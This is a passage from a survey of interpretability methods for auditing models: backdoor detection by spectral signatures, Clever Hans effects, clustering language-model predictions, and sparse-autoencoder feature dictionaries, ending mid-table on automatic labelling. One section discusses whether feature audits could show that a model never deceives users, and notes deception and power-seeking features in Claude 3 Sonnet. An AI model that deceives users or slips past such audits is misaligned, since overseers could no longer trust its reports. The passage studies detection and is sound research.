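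A backdoor is normally deliberate. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a grey pixel in a fixed place, to training pictures from several classes and changes their labels to one target class. Nothing else in those pictures predicts the new label, so the classifier learns to assign the target class whenever the trigger is present, regardless of what else the picture shows.

If the auditor has the altered pictures, a backdoor can be easier to find than a natural artefact. One detection method, called spectral signatures, takes all the pictures with a given label and finds the direction $v$ along which their activations vary most. It then gives each picture $x_i$ an outlier score:

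$$\tau_i = \big((a(x_i) - \hat a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $a(x_i)$ is the picture's activations and $\hat a$ is the average for the label. A dog picture that an attacker has relabelled "horse" is likely to score highly, because it looks nothing like the other horse pictures. A horse picture with a copyright tag stands out much less, because it still shows a horse. Anders and colleagues found natural artefacts harder to detect for similar reasons.

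However, the altered pictures are usually no longer in the dataset after training, so an auditor who receives the classifier and the original dataset has no picture containing the trigger. The target class is still on the list of classes, but the auditor could study every picture of it without seeing the backdoor at work. Synthetic images made from PCA components would probably not help much, because the components come from those same pictures.

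### Spurious strategies without classes

Models can also learn spurious strategies when their training data has no class labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) studied models that learn what normal pictures look like and flag unusual ones. The researchers computed which pixels had led each model to flag a picture and compared them with human annotations of the anomaly. Every model sometimes relied on the wrong pixels, each in its own way. Combining several models reduced the problem.

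*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) reports that spurious strategies are widespread in unsupervised models more generally. The researchers again used explanation methods based on layer-wise relevance propagation. They are particularly concerned because developers build many other applications on these models. Bender and colleagues cite large models for analysing tissue samples, which encode differences between scanners and laboratory procedures along with the biology.

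Such a model has no fixed list of classes until somebody builds a classifier on it. A trace of the scanner may be harmless in one application but determine the predictions in another, for instance if most of the cancer samples came from one hospital. A per-class audit of one application therefore provides little evidence about the next.

### How reliable are the groups?

Many methods for repairing a classifier require knowing which training pictures contain the spurious feature. Auditors can try to identify these pictures with spectral relevance analysis, which groups pictures by their attribution maps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how well this works when the pictures with the feature are already known.

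The researchers trained classifiers on five two-class tasks, each with a known spurious feature. They used two versions of every dataset except the one of ovarian follicles. In one task, the classifier had to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones, and most of the smiling faces had a bolder watermark. The two classes and two kinds of watermark made four groups. In one version of this dataset, the two groups that followed the pattern had 490 pictures each, and the two that broke it had ten each.

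| Task | Spurious feature | Share of each recovered group that belonged in it |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 82% to 100% |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 20% to 99% in one version, no usable groups in the other |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast from the hospital | 65% to 100% in one version, incomplete groups in the other |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 63% to 97% |
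| Blond hair or not | Gender | No usable groups in either version |

The lowest figure comes from unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. The analysis put 30 pictures in that group, and only six belonged there.

Even these results needed a lot of human help. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers plotted the pictures in two dimensions and drew the groups by hand. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt someone without that knowledge could get the same results. Sometimes the pictures grouped by another feature, such as a black bar across some tissue images or the background colour of the portraits. The classifiers may have been using these features too, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

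These were hard conditions because the exceptions made up only 2% of a class in most of the datasets, whereas about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC carried the copyright tag. The watermark was also on every face and varied only in how bold it was, while a horse picture either has the tag or doesn't. The results therefore suggest that rare or gradual strategies are easy to miss, but they don't undermine the discovery of the horse tag.

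Errors in the groups can make a repair harmful. One method penalises the classifier for responding to the spurious feature. On the follicle pictures, the original classifier averaged 72.5% accuracy across the four groups. This method raised the average to 79.8% with the true groups but lowered it to 68.8% with the recovered ones. Another method did slightly better with the recovered groups than with the true ones, so part of the difference may be chance.

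Bender and colleagues propose a repair that doesn't require dividing the data into groups. A generative model alters a picture until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the picture's true class has changed. For example, the generative model might alter a picture of a blond woman until the classifier labels it "not blond", but the result is a picture of a blond man. The teacher still labels him blond, which exposes the classifier's reliance on gender, and the picture is added to the training data with the correct label.

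In Delzer and Bender's comparison, this method had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions, but it brought no improvement on one of the others. Bender helped to develop the method, and the teacher in the comparison was a model trained on balanced data rather than a person. The method would also be hard to apply to ImageNet, because each alteration moves a picture from one class towards one other, and with 1,000 classes every picture would have 999 possible targets. Delzer and Bender warn that the number of alterations could quickly become infeasible with more than two classes.

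## Grouping next-token predictions by how the model makes them

An auditor of a language model can skip sorting by class and group the model's next-token predictions directly by strategy. Each prediction consists of a token and the text before it. For each one, the auditor computes a signature, a list of numbers that reflects how the model's internals handled the prediction, and then clusters predictions with similar signatures. Spectral relevance analysis did this for the pictures of one class, using heat maps as the signatures. Language models need a different signature, and the auditor has no class label to identify what the members of a cluster have in common.

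### Quanta discovery from gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that what a language model learns is made up of separate pieces, called quanta. A quantum could be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a numbered list. If this is right, understanding a model would mean listing its quanta, and an audit could in principle list them all.

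Their method for finding quanta uses gradients. The loss on a prediction is high when the model gave the correct token a low probability. The gradient of the loss has one entry for every weight in the network, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. For token $y_i$ after text $x_i$, in a model $f$ with weights $\theta$, the gradient is

$$g_i = \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

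If the model uses the same part of the network for two predictions, the weights in that part should have similar entries in both gradients. The researchers measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

They convert each value to an angle and then apply spectral clustering, the type of algorithm that also sorted the horse pictures.

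They tried this on a Pythia model with 19 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. They took 10,000 predictions from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and sorted them into 400 clusters. They used only predictions where the model gave the correct token a probability above 90%, because a model may have no mechanism for a prediction it gets wrong. They also left out tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text. These choices suit a search for skills, but they remove the model's mistakes, which an auditor would especially want to see.

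Many but not all of the clusters were coherent. In one, the model continued number sequences, and the predicted tokens were different numbers. Most clusters, however, contained predictions of a single token. When the researchers read these, they usually found that the predictions shared a reason as well as a token. Even so, much of the result resembles a list of tokens, with some tokens split across several clusters.

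The method assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum, or skill, which Michaud and colleagues call probably unrealistic. They compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. If a prediction depended on one skill, its loss should drop once, at the size where models acquire that skill. For most tokens the loss fell at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute. A method that puts each prediction in one cluster can show at most one of those skills.

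The researchers also ran the method on an artificial task for which they knew the correct grouping. It had 500 subtasks, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common one was proportional to $i^{-1.4}$. Gradients from the same subtask were more alike on average than gradients from different ones. But cluster sizes fell off more slowly than subtask frequencies, with an exponent of about −1.1 instead of −1.4. Cluster sizes are therefore an unreliable guide to how often a model uses a skill, even when a correct list of skills exists.

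### Attaching a circuit to each cluster

A cluster indicates that the model handles some predictions alike, but not how it handles them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, added a step to find out. They clustered predictions made by Pythia-70M and then looked for each cluster's circuit, the set of internal features that its predictions depend on. The features came from sparse autoencoders. To score a feature $a$, they estimate what would happen to the loss $m$ on input $x$ if they set the feature to zero:

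$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)) - m(x)$$

Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the method uses gradients to approximate each feature's effect. It keeps the features whose effect exceeds a threshold, then looks for links between them in a similar way. The process needs almost no human input and produced thousands of circuits from raw text.

Marks and colleagues describe the evaluation of these clusters and circuits as an open problem. They could evaluate circuits for tasks that they had defined themselves. On the task of matching a verb to its subject, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 individual neurons to account for half. (A node is either a feature or the part of an activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce.)

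They also trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but the training data included only male professors and female nurses. A person inspected the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. Removing those features raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. The inspector could judge the features because the classifier had a defined purpose and every biography had a correct label. An automatically discovered cluster has no stated purpose, so nobody can evaluate its circuit in the same way.

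The circuits showed that a cluster can contain more than one strategy. One cluster's circuit had two separate mechanisms for predicting "to", although the predictions appeared to have a single reason. One mechanism recognises words that "to" can follow directly, as in "they were excited to", and the other recognises an object that can come between the verb and "to", as in "they asked us to". A cluster of number sequences also combined several mechanisms. Some features add one to many different numbers, while others respond only to a specific repeated pattern.

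Checking every cluster this closely would take a lot of reading. The researchers published all their circuits online, but most have no labels. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) notes that one circuit can contain hundreds of features, too many to inspect by hand, and proposes a way to group them automatically. A higher threshold makes a circuit smaller but leaves more out. For one type of subject–verb agreement, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until they had 86 nodes to label, and that circuit accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

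### Susceptibility clusters

Gordon and colleagues use a signature based on many slightly altered copies of the model. They repeatedly make small changes to the trained weights, favouring changes that keep the overall loss low, and record which quantities rise and fall together. For a component $C$ of the network, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), the susceptibility of token $y$ after text $x$ is

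$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

Here $w$ is the altered weights, and $\phi_C(w)$ is how much the model's average loss rises when only the weights in $C$ change. The second term is the loss on this prediction, $\ell_{xy}(w)$, minus the average loss, $L(w)$. The susceptibility is strongly negative if changes to $C$ that raise the average loss raise the loss on this prediction even more. Pythia-14M has 32 components, so each prediction has a signature of 32 susceptibilities.

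The researchers took 60,000 predictions from each of 13 collections in the Pile, including computer code, court opinions, medical abstracts, company emails and generated maths problems. They linked each of the 780,000 predictions to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with few links to the outside. The measure for this is conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S, \bar S)}{\min(\mathrm{vol}(S), \mathrm{vol}(\bar S))}$$

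The numerator is the total weight of the links that leave the group $S$. The denominator is the total weight of the links attached to predictions in $S$ or to predictions outside it, whichever is smaller. An isolated group scores near 0 and a random one near 1.

The algorithm starts from a random prediction, ranks the others by how easily a random walk from there reaches them, and cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. Many predictions lie in a dense central mass with no clear boundaries. When the algorithm starts in this mass, it discards the predictions it reached and tries again elsewhere. It stops when fewer than 0.1% of predictions remain unvisited. The algorithm found 510 clusters, a number the researchers didn't set in advance.

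A prediction can be visited without being placed in a cluster. The clusters have 976 members on average, so if none overlap, together they hold about 498,000 predictions, or 64% of the sample. Any overlap would lower that share, so at least a third of the predictions belong to no cluster. These shares apply only to this sample, which gives equal weight to 13 collections that people don't read or write in equal amounts.

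The theory behind the method offers a possible reason for the leftovers. Gordon and colleagues describe text as a mixture of patterns, which they call modes, and show that

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

where $\alpha$ stands for a pattern in the preceding text and $\beta$ for a pattern in the next token. The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how far that pair of patterns explains why $y$ follows $x$, $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to the pair, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant. Predictions should cluster when they share one dominant pattern that the model responds to strongly. A prediction with several reasons behind it gets a blend of responses, and may end up in the central mass. Computing the modes themselves would require the full probability distribution of text, which nobody has, so there is no independent list against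 which to check the 510 clusters.

Most of the clusters are easy to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. In most of the 30 random clusters they examined, a single theme fitted more than 90% of the predictions. The 510 clusters do not all represent distinct strategies. Four consist of the word "and", mostly in lists or technical writing, and the same autoencoder feature matches all four. One skill can also involve many clusters. Writing a tag in HTML, the markup language used in web pages, involves separate clusters for the opening bracket, the tag's name, its attributes and the closing tag.

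As a check, the researchers compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. They counted a feature as a match for a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of a sample of the cluster's predictions. By this measure, 259 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Nearly all the matched features were active on fewer than 5% of the predictions from other clusters. No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used features from Pythia-70M, which may have lowered the match rate.

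The comparison is good evidence that many of the clusters are real, since two quite different methods found them. It provides little evidence about whether the set of clusters is complete. The autoencoders had about 98,000 features across the three layers tested, and the researchers did not check how many of those have a corresponding cluster. The comparison also cannot reveal patterns that both methods missed.

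### Gradient Atoms

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, drops the assumption that each item belongs to one group. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 documents, each consisting of an instruction and a response. The signature is again a gradient, but there is one for each document instead of one for each token, and it covers only the 2.2 million weights that the fine-tuning adjusted. Rosser compressed each gradient to 6,800 numbers and approximated it as a combination of a few entries from a list of 500 "atoms":

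$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} \alpha_{ij}\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is an atom and $\alpha_{ij}$, which is usually zero, is how much of it document $i$ contains. A document that combines arithmetic with a bulleted list could therefore contain one atom for each.

Rosser measures an atom's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents that use it most. Only five of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5. They correspond to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and the remaining 457 scored below 0.1. Rosser considers most of the atoms to be noise or overly broad mixtures. The 50 most coherent atoms also include duplicates, with three for grammar correction and five for writing code.

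The results depend heavily on a setting that limits how many atoms each document uses. At a tenth of the chosen value, a typical atom covered about 2,500 documents, half the dataset, and three atoms scored above 0.5. At ten times the chosen value, no document used any atom.

Rosser then tested five atoms by adding them to the model's weights or subtracting them. The atom for bulleted lists had a coherence of only 0.103, but it raised the share of answers with bullets from 33% to 94% in one direction and lowered it to zero in the other. The atom for yes-or-no answers had a coherence of 0.647 but raised the share of such answers only from 39% to 51%, though it too could lower the share to zero. Atoms with low coherence can therefore have large effects on behaviour. All five scored above 0.1, so it remains unclear whether any of the 457 atoms that scored no higher than 0.1 also have large effects.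 An auditor can't safely discard those 457, but can't assume that each of the 500 atoms represents a behaviour either.

The list also describes only what the model learned from these 5,000 documents, not the whole model, and Rosser acknowledges that the documents may not cover rare behaviours.

### A short list of reasoning mechanisms

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to list the kinds of intermediate step that reasoning models write out before they answer, and to keep the list short enough for a person to read in a few minutes. They had nine models, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, answer about 12,000 exam questions from many subjects, then split the written reasoning into about 430,000 sentences.

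The signature of a sentence is the average of its tokens' activations. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with only 5 to 50 entries on these signatures. The autoencoders in Gordon and colleagues' comparison had 32,768 entries per layer. At most three entries could be active for any sentence in the smaller autoencoders. A language model then read 200 example sentences for each entry and wrote a description and a title, such as "Applying Known Formulas" or "Stating Intermediate Results".

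To choose the number of entries, they tried every multiple of five from 5 to 50 at six layers of each model. They scored each combination by averaging three measures, all of which rely on a language model's judgement:

- Consistency is how accurately the language model can use the descriptions to tell which sentences belong to a category.
- Completeness is how well sentences fit the category they are in, on a scale from 0 to 10.
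- Independence is the share of pairs of categories that the language model considers clearly different.

The scores rose with the number of categories, but the gains levelled off at around 10 to 20. For the final lists, the researchers chose 5 to 15 categories, depending on the model. This is a reasonable way to find a useful summary, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. The "completeness" score measures how well sentences fit the listed categories, and a rare missing category would barely change it. If one sentence in a thousand belonged to a missing category, and the language model rated its fit at 0 instead of 10, the average would fall by only 0.01 points. The ratings are also noisy. When people repeated the three kinds of judgement, their agreement with the language model was between 0.45 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

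The list is at least repeatable. For one model, Venhoff and colleagues trained a 15-entry autoencoder five times from different random starting points. On average, 93.3% of the entries in one run had a close match in another.

They also tested whether the categories affect reasoning. Each reasoning model has a base model, the version from before it learned to reason at length. When the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers identified the category active in the reasoning model and altered the base model's activations to encourage that kind of step. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers, this closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning models on three sets of maths problems. Picking the category at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap in the two models they checked, so the distinctions between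 categories matter.

For the five models whose training included imitating written-out reasoning, the same procedure closed only about 11% of the gap. The researchers conclude that these models learned mechanisms their base models lack, but they acknowledge that their method of altering the activations could explain the low figure. The lists for both kinds of model had received similar quality scores, so a high score does not guarantee that the categories will pass a causal test.

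### What a cluster establishes

A cluster shows that a model's internals behave similarly across a set of predictions. As with clusters of heat maps, only an intervention, like those of Rosser or Venhoff and colleagues, can show that the model depends on a shared mechanism. Someone must also still judge whether the strategy is spurious, without labels to check against.

A cluster may also reflect the text as much as the model. Gordon and colleagues took the clusters from Pythia-14M and measured their conductance using signatures from five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters were clearly better separated than random groups in every model, so they are not a quirk of one small network. This suggests that many of them are patterns in the Pile that any model trained on it would learn, whereas an auditor is often looking for something peculiar to one model.

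The clusters depend on which text is sampled. Several of the 510 clusters exist only because the sample included emails from the energy company Enron. One of them groups predictions of "ENRON" after the @ sign in an email address. Michaud and colleagues also applied their method to a model trained on simple children's stories, where one cluster grouped predictions of "time" after "Once upon a". A strategy that a model uses only in kinds of text missing from the sample can't form a cluster, just as an image audit can't find a backdoor if none of its images contain the trigger.

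Rare strategies are easy to miss even when the text includes them. Gordon and colleagues' algorithm rejects any group with fewer than 20 members. A strategy that the model used once per 100,000 predictions would appear about eight times in their sample, too few to form a group. A deployed model that produces billions of tokens a day would use that strategy tens of thousands of times.

The clustering also depends on the signature. When Gordon and colleagues altered the weights with random noise, without favouring changes that keep the loss low, they found 288 clusters with an average of 567 members. These held about 21% of the sample, compared with 64% under the original signature, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. The researchers take this as evidence that their original signature captures more of the model's structure. The share of predictions in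 clusters therefore depends partly on the method, and a better signature might raise it further.

### From small models to deployed ones

A larger model presumably has more strategies, but Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters when they ran the whole procedure on larger models.

| Pythia model | Clusters found |
|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 510 |
| 31 million | 358 |
| 70 million | 254 |
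| 160 million | 311 |
| 410 million | 241 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 |

Most of the patterns in the larger models had already appeared in the smallest one. The researchers suggest this may be because altered weights are harder to sample in a large network, distances between longer signatures are noisier, or a model that responds to more patterns has less distinct clusters. If the last explanation is right, the method becomes less informative as models become more capable.

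The amount of computation is another obstacle. Computing the signatures took up to five days on 16 to 40 high-end graphics processors, depending on the model. Michaud and colleagues call their method unscalable because each gradient has one number per weight and the algorithm compares every pair of predictions. Marks and colleagues grouped 100,000 predictions by compressing each gradient to 30,000 numbers and using a simpler clustering algorithm, but their model had only 70 million parameters.

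The studies of larger models used coarser units. Rosser worked with a model of 4 billion parameters but grouped whole documents. Venhoff and colleagues studied models of up to 32 billion parameters but averaged over sentences and allowed at most 15 categories in the final lists. Many deployed models are larger still. The largest OPT model, released in 2022, has 175 billion parameters, 125 times as many as the largest Pythia model in the table and 12,500 times as many as the smallest. Pythia-14M is also too limited to hold a conversation, so its 510 clusters could not include a strategy for flattering or misleading a user.

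## Feature dictionaries as catalogues of a model's concepts

Clustering shows how a model handled the predictions in one sample of text. Other researchers try to list the concepts a model uses across all text. If a model represents each concept as a feature, meaning a direction in its activations, an auditor could list the features and study them one at a time. Such a list is called a feature dictionary, and researchers usually build one with a sparse autoencoder.

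### Enumerative safety

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains why a complete list of a model's features would be valuable for safety. Researchers would like to establish claims such as "a model will never lie", but testing covers only the inputs that someone has tried. Olah suggests that enumerating a complete set of features might, in some sense, cover all of a model's behaviour. This idea is called enumerative safety, and Olah describes it as vague and highly speculative.

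Feature dictionaries are appealing because a fairly short list can describe an enormous number of internal states. If a dictionary has a million features and 100 are active at any one token, there are about $10^{442}$ possible combinations, but the auditor has only a million entries to read. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) note that the space of possible activations grows exponentially with the size of the model. They see no way to search it without first breaking it into parts that people can understand separately.

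A feature may also reveal a behaviour that never occurs in the auditor's sample. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that some features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet respond both to examples of something and to abstract discussion of it. One, for instance, responds to code with security vulnerabilities and to text about such vulnerabilities. An auditor could therefore find this feature in a sample that contains no vulnerable code, but not by looking only at the model's outputs.

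In its simplest form, the auditor's conclusion would be that no feature does X, where X might be deceiving the user. But a capable model needs to represent deception to make sense of a crime novel, so the mere existence of a deception feature proves little. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, and they warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A more useful conclusion would be that no deception feature influences what the model tells users about its own work. To reach it, an auditor needs five premises:

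1. The model computes with features, and nothing important happens outside them.
2. The list contains every feature the model uses, at every layer, including those that matter only in rare situations.
3. The description of each feature is right about when the feature is active and how it affects the output.
4. The behaviour in question depends on a feature, or a pattern of features, that the auditor would recognise.
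5. Someone, or some trustworthy system, checks the whole list.

Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their list of features is incomplete. These gaps matter more in an exhaustive audit than in a summary of typical behaviour, because one missing or misdescribed feature could falsify a claim that the model never does something.

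### Why neurons can't serve as the list

A network's neurons form a finite list, but many of them have no single meaning. Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works because few features are active at the same time.

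A model designed to avoid superposition can still learn neurons that respond to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to two features, the model must always guess between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two features.

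### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder leaves the model unchanged and learns features from its activations. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations $x$ at one layer for every token. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder first computes how active each of $F$ features is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

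Here $e_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that the autoencoder learns for feature $i$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is a sparse code, a list of $F$ numbers that are nearly all zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the directions of the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and together these directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to minimise the average of

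$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations, and the second is a penalty for using features. Suppose activating a feature at strength 2, with a direction of length 1, would reduce the squared error by 3. The feature is worth using when $\lambda = 1$, because the penalty is 2, but not when $\lambda = 2$, because the penalty is 4. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by combining tiny activations with very long directions.

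Raising $\lambda$ therefore leaves fewer active features to read for each token but makes the copy of the activations worse. Newer designs control the number of active features more directly. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) penalise the count itself and aim for a chosen number between 10 and 150. They measure what the copy loses by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and recording how much worse it predicts text. In one of their smaller models, allowing more active features improved the copy without much effect on how interpretable the features were, so the trade-off may be mild within that range.

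In the formula that Fel and colleagues used for image classifiers, $A \approx UV^\top$, the sparse autoencoder is the case in which

$$U = \psi(A), \qquad \|U\|_0 \le K$$

The encoder $\psi$ computes the sparse codes $U$ from the activations $A$, with a limit $K$ on the number of non-zero entries, and the columns of $V$ are the feature directions. A language model's dictionary comes from tokens of every kind, not from the pictures of one class as a classifier's concepts did, so the auditor doesn't know in advance which outputs a feature helps to produce.

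### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. It was still unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

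On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to neuroscience. Many responded to the same concept in different languages, and some responded to images although the dictionary was trained only on text. The researchers also found features related to sycophancy, bias and power-seeking, and showed that changing a feature's activation could change the model's behaviour in a way that matched the feature's description.

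Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. A dead feature may just be rare, because a feature that is active once in 100 million tokens would usually not be active in a sample of 10 million.

### From a list to an atlas

Features in a dictionary are numbered in arbitrary order, so an auditor can't tell from the number that feature 9,493,533 in the largest Claude dictionary responds to discussion of the brain. Researchers therefore build maps and browsers. A map places features with similar directions close together, so an auditor who finds one relevant feature can look at its neighbours. Bricken and colleagues used UMAP, the technique behind the ImageNet strategic cluster graphs, to map 4,096 features from one dictionary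 together with 512 from a smaller one. Their browser shows the text that activates each feature most and the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. A separate view shows every feature active at each token in 25 texts.

Olah hopes that this kind of organisation will make very long lists manageable. A large database is understandable because its entries follow a structure, and features may follow one too. Earlier work found neurons that seem to stand for "token X in language Y". If a model had such a feature for 1,000 tokens in each of ten languages, an auditor could describe all 10,000 with one rule. This would save much reading, but the auditor would still need to check for features that don't follow the rule.

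An auditor also has no complete list of concepts to check a feature atlas against. On a map of the ImageNet classes, an auditor could see which of the 1,000 had no entry. But a gap between two groups of language-model features might mean either that the model has no concepts there or that the dictionary failed to learn them.

### Public dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

Much larger collections are now public. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, which it described as, to its knowledge, the largest open-source set of interpretability tools from an AI lab. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it. The collection covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries at three points in each layer, mostly with 16,000 or 256,000 features. Four layers of each model also have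 dictionaries with about a million features, roughly a thirtieth as many as the largest Claude dictionary.

The Gemma collection also includes dictionaries for the chat versions of the models. The researchers made these by further training the ordinary dictionaries on the models' own replies to user prompts. This matters for an audit because a dictionary trained only on web pages and books may have few features for things that happen mainly in conversation.

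Alibaba's Qwen team followed with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven Qwen models. Each dictionary has between about 32,000 and 131,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. The wider dictionaries for Qwen3-30B-A3B contain about 6.3 million features across 48 layers. The number of distinct concepts is probably much lower, since dictionaries for different layers often contain nearly the same feature. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, by He, Wang and colleagues, covers three chat models from the same family.

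Dictionaries for the biggest models are harder to produce and use. The interpretability company Goodfire published two for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and its *under the hood of a reasoning model* describes them as the first public ones for a model of that scale. Most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, so Goodfire also published databases of the text that activates each feature most. Dictionaries for larger models also need richer training data, according to Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, because these models encode more concepts and finer distinctions.

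Neuronpedia (2026) is a website where anyone can browse many of these collections by searching the descriptions, opening a feature by its number or viewing one at random. It has about 80,000 features from a single layer of Qwen3.5-27B.

Researchers tend to consult a dictionary about a specific problem instead of reading it through. The Qwen team had a model that mixed Chinese into its reply to an English prompt. They ranked the features by their activity during the reply, found one for Chinese near the top and suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared. They knew what was wrong before they consulted the dictionary, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault has no such starting point and may have to read every entry.

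### How long it would take to read one

At the ImageNet pace of 45 seconds an entry, reading the largest Claude dictionary would take

$$\frac{34{,}000{,}000 \times 45}{3{,}600} = 425{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

| Dictionary | Hours for all features | Hours without dead features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million features | 12,500 | 12,250 |
| 4 million | 50,000 | 32,500 |
| 34 million | 425,000 | 148,750 |

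The ImageNet audit took 13 hours, whereas someone working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 200 years to go through the largest dictionary, or about 74 years if they skipped the dead features.

The ImageNet labeller looked at ten components in 45 seconds, so the pace per feature could in theory be ten times faster. At that pace, the largest dictionary would still take 42,500 hours. Reading 20 passages of text also takes longer than glancing at a few pictures, and these figures cover only one layer of the model. A large team could finish the work, but probably not each time a company released a new model.

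### Automatic labelling

Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions. They usually start by running a large amount of text through the model being studied and collecting the passages in which a feature is most active. A second language model reads these passages, often with highlights on the words where the feature is most active, and writes a short description of what the passages have in common.

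A separate test then checks the description. McDougall and colleagues show a language model the description and a shuffled set of passages, and ask it to pick out those that activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a description matched the text at which a feature was active, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Researchers can also write new passages that fit the description and measure whether they activate the feature. McDougall and colleagues say there is still no agreed measure of the quality of a dictionary or its features.

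Scores on the new-passage test can be poor. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, had a language model write ten passages for each description and compared them with 1,000 random ones. If $A_1$ holds the feature's activations on the new passages and $A_0$ its activations on the random ones, the score is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}$$

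The score is the share of pairs in which the passage that fits the description activates the feature more than the other passage does. A perfect description would score 1, and a random one about 0.5.

PRISM is a method designed mainly to describe features with several meanings. It takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, had earlier been labelled "possibly monosemantic", or possibly having a single meaning. Using PRISM, the researchers found that it responds to quantities and indefinite articles, among other things.

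| Type of feature | Earlier method | PRISM, average of five descriptions | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
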